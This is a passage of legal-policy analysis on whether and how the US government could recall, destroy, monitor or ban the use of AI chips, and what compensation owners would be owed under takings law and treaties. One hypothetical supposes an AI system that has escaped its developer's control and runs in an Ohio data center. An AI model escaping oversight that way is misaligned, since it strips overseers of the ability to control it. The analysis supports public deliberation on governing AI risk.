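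The president can also act only on property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest." A chip that an American cloud company leases to a Saudi customer might meet this test, because a lease is an interest in property. A chip that Microsoft owns outright and uses for American customers almost certainly would not, even though a Taiwanese factory made it. IEEPA mostly lets the president freeze property, not keep it. The president can permanently confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

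In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that IEEPA did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. A ban on using chips would fit the act's wording better than a tariff did, because the act lets the president "prohibit" the "holding" or "use" of foreign-linked property but never mentions taxes. But three of the six, including Chief Justice John Roberts, added that a president who claims such a large power needs clear authorization from Congress, even under an emergency statute. The other three decided the case on the ordinary meaning of the words alone. An order to retire American-owned chips would probably fail under either approach, because most of those chips have no foreign interest attached.

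### The Defense Production Act and the steel mills

The Defense Production Act of 1950 once gave the president a more suitable power. Its Title II allowed him to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The president can still require companies to put federal contracts ahead of other customers. He could use this power to make Nvidia fill a Pentagon order first, but not to make Microsoft hand over chips it has already installed. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The government would struggle to justify that finding for chips if its goal were to reduce the number in use.

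The act also prohibits hoarding of materials the president has designated as scarce. In 2020 federal officials used this provision to obtain about 192,000 N95 masks from a Brooklyn man suspected of hoarding, and paid him pre-pandemic prices. Hoarding means holding more than one reasonably needs, or holding goods to resell at inflated prices, so a cloud company that runs its chips every day is not hoarding them.

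The most useful surviving power is probably the power to demand information from companies. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the act to order companies to report large computing clusters, though Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could use the same power to start a register of chips before asking Congress for anything else. But the maximum fine for refusing is only $10,000, and a House bill would raise it to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

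Most of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress set that date in a stopgap spending law, whose text appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported the law's signing in early September. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, so another short extension is likely, but the act did lapse for part of October and November 2025. A House bill would extend it to 2031 and let the president give federal orders priority only during a declared emergency or disaster.

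Without a statute, the president would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, as Harry Truman did in April 1952. Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no such power. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. A president who seized chips today would have a weaker case than Truman, because Congress has since let the requisition power lapse.

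### A statute, with or without a treaty

Congress could order the surrender under its power to regulate interstate commerce, because companies buy chips across state lines and rent them out over the internet. If the United States joined an international agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, Congress would normally still have to pass a statute to bind private owners. A treaty can't remove the Fifth Amendment's requirement to compensate owners. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let owners sue the United States if international inspectors took their property, and a chip treaty would need something similar.

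The statute should name the official who gives the order. In 1933, prosecutors lost part of their case against Frederick Campbell because the wrong official had signed the order. The statute should also set the payment rules, so that owners know before the deadline what they will get.

A taking must be for a public use, but this would hardly prevent a recall, because preventing a disaster would surely count as a public purpose. The Supreme Court rarely second-guesses legislatures on this point, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it even let a city take private land for another private party to develop. Some people oppose buying property simply to stop others from using it. In July 2026, Nashville's mayor proposed condemning land to keep a data center off it, and *Stealing land in data center fight* (Dew, 2026) calls this an abuse of eminent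 domain. Dew works for a property-rights group, and the courts have so far given governments much more room than he would.

### Four kinds of order

Whether the government owes owners compensation depends heavily on what it orders them to do. The likely results below assume a valid federal statute that applies to lawfully bought chips.

| Order | What the owner keeps | Is payment likely? |
|---|---|---|
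| Hand over the chips for destruction | Nothing | Yes |
| Destroy the chips | Scrap | Unsettled, but probably yes |
| Put the chips in a monitored facility | Title and income from permitted work | Usually no |
| Stop using the chips | Title and perhaps some resale value | Probably no for a short pause; unsettled for a permanent ban |

The conclusions in this section are estimates, because no court has ruled on a recall of AI chips. Courts reject many kinds of takings claims outright, according to the law review article *Per Se Non-Takings*, but the current Supreme Court increasingly sides with property owners.

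### Seizing the chips

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is the closest precedent for a recall in which owners deliver their chips to the government. A Depression-era program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, which could sell it or give it away. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking and that the government must pay for movable goods just as it must for land.

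Justia's *Just Compensation*, a guide to the case law, summarizes three arguments that the government lost. The government had to pay the raisin growers even though they were entitled to any net proceeds from the sale of the raisins and had chosen to enter the raisin business. The Court also refused to deduct the value of the stable raisin prices that the program gave growers. A government that seized chips therefore could not deduct the value of protecting their owners from dangerous AI.

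The decision left the government one possible argument. The Court distinguished raisins from pesticides, whose makers can be required to disclose trade secrets in return for a license to sell something dangerous. Congress could similarly license AI chips and require owners to surrender them later as a condition of the license. This might work for chips bought after the licensing law, since buyers would know the terms, but it would be much less convincing for chips that people already owned. Even for new purchases, owners could object that the government may not make them give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to use ordinary computing equipment.

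Merrill argues in *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* that the Constitution requires payment when the government takes property to use it in a project. On this view, the government might owe nothing if it destroyed the chips, because it would not be using them, but it would owe their full value if it moved them to its own laboratory. Relying on this distinction would be risky for the government, because the Court in *Horne* focused on what the growers had lost.

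Recent commentary on AI and takings mostly concerns property other than chips. After Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of major AI companies, the law professor Ilya Somin argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that Congress would have to pay for the stock, even if it called the seizure a tax. Somin is a strong critic of government control, but his basic point is widely accepted, and he cites two takings scholars with very different politics who agree that outright confiscation requires payment. The same reasoning applies at least as well to chips as to shares in the companies that own them.

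### Ordering owners to destroy them

If owners must destroy the chips themselves, officials never take possession. Judges in the bump stock cases disagreed about whether this matters.

The government would probably cite *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) to defend an order to destroy AI chips without compensation, but the case provides little support for one. Federal rules prohibited the sale of eagle feathers, including those in artifacts that people had owned before the law protected the birds. The Supreme Court held that traders were not entitled to compensation because they had lost only one right in the "bundle" that makes up property. They could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. An owner ordered to destroy an H100 could do none of those things with it.

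Owners would rely on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then prohibited him from building on them. The Court held that the government must generally pay when a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land. The main exception is for uses that property or nuisance law already prohibited.

*Lucas* may not apply to movable goods. The Court warned that owners of such goods should expect that new rules might make the goods worthless, at least where the only profitable use is to sell them. AI chips make money by running, so the warning applies less clearly to them than to a trader's stock of feathers. The lower courts haven't settled the issue. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes a case about tobacco formulas in which two judges ruled for the companies but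 disagreed about whether the *Lucas* rule extended beyond land. Musser's subject is laws that force AI companies to disclose trade secrets, but chip owners would face the same uncertainty.

Ordering owners to destroy their chips without compensation is therefore legally risky. Even if the government won the argument over who carried out the destruction, it would save little money if it then lost under *Lucas*.

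### Keeping title in a monitored facility

Courts would probably judge the monitoring plan by Scher and colleagues under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court held that the city owed nothing, largely because the owner could still run the station and earn a reasonable return. Courts applying the decision weigh how much money the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action.

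A cloud company that could still rent out its chips for approved work would probably lose under this test. Its income might fall by a third if customers could no longer train large models, but courts have upheld rules that caused much larger losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard even though its owner said the land's value had dropped from $800,000 to $60,000. A small company would have a better case if monitoring made its chips nearly useless, especially if it had bought them before anyone proposed such rules.

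Monitoring could still become a physical taking by accident. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) concerned a New York law that required landlords to let a cable company put equipment on their buildings. The equipment took up about one and a half cubic feet, but the Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small. If inspectors installed a government-owned monitoring device in every server, owners could make the same claim.

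Congress could avoid this by requiring owners to buy and install the device themselves. The Court noted in *Loretto* that landlords must provide smoke detectors and fire extinguishers without being paid, because no outsider occupies the building. Compensation for a physical taking can also be small. New York's cable commission had set the usual payment to a landlord at one dollar.

Requiring data centers to admit inspectors could also raise a takings problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, and that the government could require access as a condition of a license. Inspections of licensed data centers should fall under these exceptions. Having an inspector live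 on the site would be harder to defend, so it would be legally safer to monitor continuously by cable or camera and send inspectors to check the equipment.

The location of the chips would also matter. If Amazon keeps its servers in its own building, the order restricts how it uses them. But a university that must send its cluster to a government warehouse and can't get it back has lost much the same control as the raisin growers, even if it keeps legal title. Letting owners choose among approved private facilities would strengthen the government's position.

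An option to sell the chips would also make a total loss harder to prove. In 2024 TikTok argued that a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market was a taking, a claim that *TakeTok* examines. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected the claim because a sale would leave the owner with something of value. The case concerned a company, but owners who could sell a cluster at a fair price to a monitored operator would have a similar problem.

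### Banning use or cutting the power

The best precedent for switching chips off without payment is the War Production Board's order of October 1942, which closed most of the country's gold mines to free their miners and equipment for metals such as copper. The owners kept the mines but could not operate them until 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had never occupied or used the mines. The Court added that wartime economic restrictions were small compared with the uncompensated loss of life in war.

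The government would have a good case for applying this ruling to a short pause during an international crisis, but a weaker one for a permanent peacetime ban. The Court stressed that the mining order was temporary, and the gold was still in the ground when the owners returned.

A temporary ban on use would affect chips differently from land, because chips lose value quickly. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A landowner still has the land after such a ban. But if computing power keeps getting cheaper at the current rate, a $15,000 chip would fall to about $7,200 over 32 months, even if it were never used. Its owner would lose about half its value and all the income from it during the ban, which would count as a large economic loss under *Penn Central*.

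Local governments already face claims of this kind over buildings. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) discusses a federal lawsuit seeking $100 million over Hill County's moratorium on data centers. That dispute is about land and construction, but a ruling could suggest how judges will view the expectations of investors in AI facilities.

Cutting off electricity would avoid touching the chips. Whether the government had to pay could depend on whether the chips' owner had a property right to the power or only a contract to buy it. Justia describes two relevant cases from the First World War. In *Omnia*, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a customer who had contracted to buy some of it got no compensation. In *International Paper*, the government requisitioned power from a company that diverted water through a canal, and a paper mill with a property right to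 some of the water was compensated.

A data center with an ordinary electricity contract looks more like the steel customer, as do AI developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the government took chips from a cloud company, the company's customers would generally have no claim of their own for the computing time they lost.

### Danger and emergency as reasons not to pay

The government would also argue that it can destroy dangerous property without paying for it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedar trees that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards. One group of owners received $100 for removal and could keep the wood, but got nothing for the living trees. The Supreme Court held that the state could destroy one kind of property to save another that was worth more to the public.

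A government that believed AI might kill everyone could argue that choosing people over chips is much easier than choosing apples over cedars. But Virginia had good evidence that the cedars spread the disease. A chip running a weather forecast harms nobody, and the danger comes from using many chips together to build something new. This supports banning unmonitored clusters without compensation better than it supports destroying every chip. *Horne* also came after the cedar case and involved physical seizure, though Justia notes that the Court presumably meant to preserve exceptions such as the confiscation of adulterated drugs.

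The government could separately argue that an emergency excuses it from paying compensation. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' storage terminals so that Japan could not use them. The Army paid for the fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe compensation for the terminals because the Army had destroyed them in the course of fighting a war.

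If an AI system had escaped its developer's control and was running in a data center in Ohio, officials who destroyed that data center would have a strong defense under *Caltex*. A recall with a 30-day deadline and a price list would be much harder to defend as an emergency measure. Musser suggests that regulators could try both the emergency and the public health arguments to defend disclosure rules for AI, but cautions that only litigation will show whether judges accept them. Congress would be unwise to budget for a recall on the assumption that the government would owe no compensation.

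### What the government would have to pay

When the government owes compensation, it pays market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The payment is based on the owner's loss, not on what the property is worth to the government. A company that had bought chips to try to build superintelligence could not demand a share of the profits it hoped to make.

Suppose a company bought 1,000 chips for $30,000 each. Used chips of that kind sell for $15,000 just before the government announces a ban, and for $2,000 afterward, when only a few approved buyers remain. The bill could then be any of three amounts:

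- $30 million at the purchase price
- $15 million at the market price before the announcement
- $2 million at the market price after it.

If the government seized chips that a company had bought for $30 million, the company would probably receive $15 million, which is what the chips were worth before the government's announcement. It couldn't recover the other $15 million, because the chips had already lost that value through age and competition. The government could not count on paying only the $2 million they were worth after the announcement, because the announcement caused that further drop.

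The same principle can work against owners. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government had requisitioned a tugboat after its wartime need for boats pushed up prices. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government did not have to pay the part of the price its own demand had created. If government buying raised the price of a chip from $15,000 to $20,000, officials could probably still pay $15,000 for each one they seized.

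Price controls give the government its best argument for low compensation. In 1944 the army requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a company that wanted 22 cents a pound, when the legal maximum price was 6.63 cents. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the maximum price was just compensation, even though pepper keeps well and the company could have waited for controls to end.

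If Congress capped the price of AI chips alone at $2,000 shortly before seizing them, the cap would look like an attempt to avoid paying their full value. The pepper ceiling, by contrast, was part of a nationwide effort to control inflation, and the army's other suppliers had to accept the same kind of limit. The 1935 gold decisions would give the government some support, though they depended partly on its special power over money.

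The order of events could still affect compensation. If Congress validly banned the use of chips in 2027 without paying owners, and a later Congress decided in 2030 to collect the chips, the government could argue that the ban and the seizure were separate policies and that only the seizure was a taking. The owner would get the price as lowered by the ban unless a court treated both as one plan.

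### Lost business and empty buildings

Market value usually excludes the profits a business loses along with its property. The company in the example might have earned $10 million a year by renting out its chips, but it would get compensation for those earnings only to the extent that they raised the price a buyer would pay for the chips. Denmark paid its mink farmers for income they might have earned until 2030, but chip owners would get similar payments only if Congress chose to provide them.

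There are exceptions when the government temporarily takes over a whole business. During the Second World War it occupied a laundry, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court made it pay for the customers the owner had lost. The government might owe a similar payment if it ran a company's data center for two years and then gave it back.

Owners might also seek compensation for the building's lost value. When the government takes part of a piece of land, it must pay for any loss in the value of the rest. Suppose the 1,000 chips are in a building worth $10 million as an AI data center but $6 million without them. If a court treated the chips and the building as one property, compensation would rise from $15 million to $19 million. The court might not treat them that way, since chips are easy to remove and owners replace them every few years.

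Some of the compensation would go to lenders. The Supreme Court held in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that suppliers with a legal claim on unfinished boats were entitled to payment when the government took the boats and made their claims unenforceable. A bank that had accepted chips as collateral would have a similar claim. A heavily indebted cloud company could surrender every chip, receive full market value and have nothing left after repaying the bank.

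### The bill for the whole country

The next table applies the three prices from the example to the estimated US stock. It assumes that 72 percent of the world's AI chips are still in the United States at the end of 2026 and treats each H100-equivalent as one chip.

| US stock | At $2,000 | At $15,000 | At $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 million (end of 2025) | $29 billion | $216 billion | $432 billion |
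| 37.4 million (end of 2026) | $75 billion | $562 billion | $1.12 trillion |

The second row is probably too high for the prices it uses, because newer chips give more computing power per dollar. The prices are only illustrations. Even so, the choice between the price before the announcement and the price after it would make a large difference, about $187 billion for the 2025 stock.

At $15,000 a chip, the 2025 compensation bill would be about $630 for each person in the United States. Denmark's estimate for its mink was about $700 a person, so the amount would have a precedent in a rich country during an emergency. But the bill would grow quickly if Congress waited.

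Combining two kinds of order would be much cheaper. Congress could leave large data centers in private ownership under monitoring and buy only the chips outside them. If those chips were 5 percent of the 2025 stock, as in the earlier illustration, it would need to buy 720,000 of them for about $10.8 billion. It could pay well above market value and still spend far less than on a general seizure. A generous price would also improve compliance most among owners of small clusters, which are the hardest to find.

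### Suing for money, not to stop the order

Owners would usually have to hand over the chips before disputing the compensation. The government doesn't have to pay in advance as long as owners have a reliable way to get the money afterward.

In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court let owners bring takings claims against state and local governments in federal court without first seeking payment through the state. It also explained that courts would ordinarily have no reason to block a taking when the owner could get compensation. Under the Tucker Act, owners can sue the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims. The Congressional Research Service notes that this court can award money for a taking but generally can't order officials to stop it.

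An owner could still try to block an unauthorized order in court. The steel companies got their mills back from Truman in 1952 because no statute authorized his seizure, and a president who recalled chips under IEEPA would risk the same result. Any suspension of the recall would give other owners time to hide or export their chips, which is a practical reason to get a clear statute first, even when time is short.

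Suing for money can take years: owners of bump stocks are still in court over a 2018 rule. The government owes the equivalent of interest from the date of the taking, so delay costs it money too. At 4 percent, a year's delay on a $216 billion bill would add about $8.6 billion. Owners have to pay their own lawyers out of what they receive, which matters little to Microsoft but could discourage someone with 20 chips.

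A quicker claims process would help both owners and the government. Congress can let a commission or an agency set the compensation, as long as owners can ask a court to review it. Musser recommends this for trade secrets and cites *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent pesticide companies to arbitration before they could sue. For chips, a published price list with an appeal for unusual equipment would probably be enough for most owners, as it was for gun owners in Britain and Australia.

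### Foreign owners, investment treaties and Europe

Foreign owners can claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment only if they have substantial connections with the United States. A company with servers in a Virginia data center would very likely qualify. The government may confiscate enemy property without paying, but only during war. Chinese companies with chips in the United States could lose them without compensation if the two countries were fighting, but not over an ordinary trade dispute.

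Some foreign investors could also seek compensation under an investment treaty. A typical US treaty requires a government that expropriates an investment to pay its fair market value as of immediately before the expropriation, and lets the investor take a dispute to an international tribunal. The US government's 2012 model treaty also excludes any change in value that occurred because people learned of the plan early. In the example, this would rule out the $2,000 price and give the owner $15 million. But under the same model, most nondiscriminatory safety rules count as regulation that requires no payment, and a government may act to protect its essential security interests.

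Not every foreign investor is covered, since the United States has such agreements with Singapore and South Korea but not with China. American companies with chips abroad would have to check the host country's agreements. A US order could also cover those chips, because Congress can tell American companies what to do with property overseas. However, US officials could not enter a foreign data center without the host country's permission.

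European governments would have more freedom over the price. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that takes someone's property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. In *Lithgow v. the United Kingdom* (1986), a case about Britain's nationalization of aircraft and shipbuilding companies, the European Court of Human Rights held that the amount could be less than full market value. A monitoring rule would probably count as a control of use, for which governments often owe nothing, as in the case of Britain's handgun dealers. The European Union's charter requires "fair compensation" when a government takes people's possessions, and also allows governments to regulate how people use them.

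Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations suggests how these rules might work for a technology that a government comes to see as too dangerous. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament set fixed dates for shutting the reactors down. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that this was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants. It still required some compensation, partly for investments companies had made after an earlier law let the reactors run longer. The Swedish company Vattenfall had also sued Germany before an international tribunal. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion to settle both sets of claims, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall.
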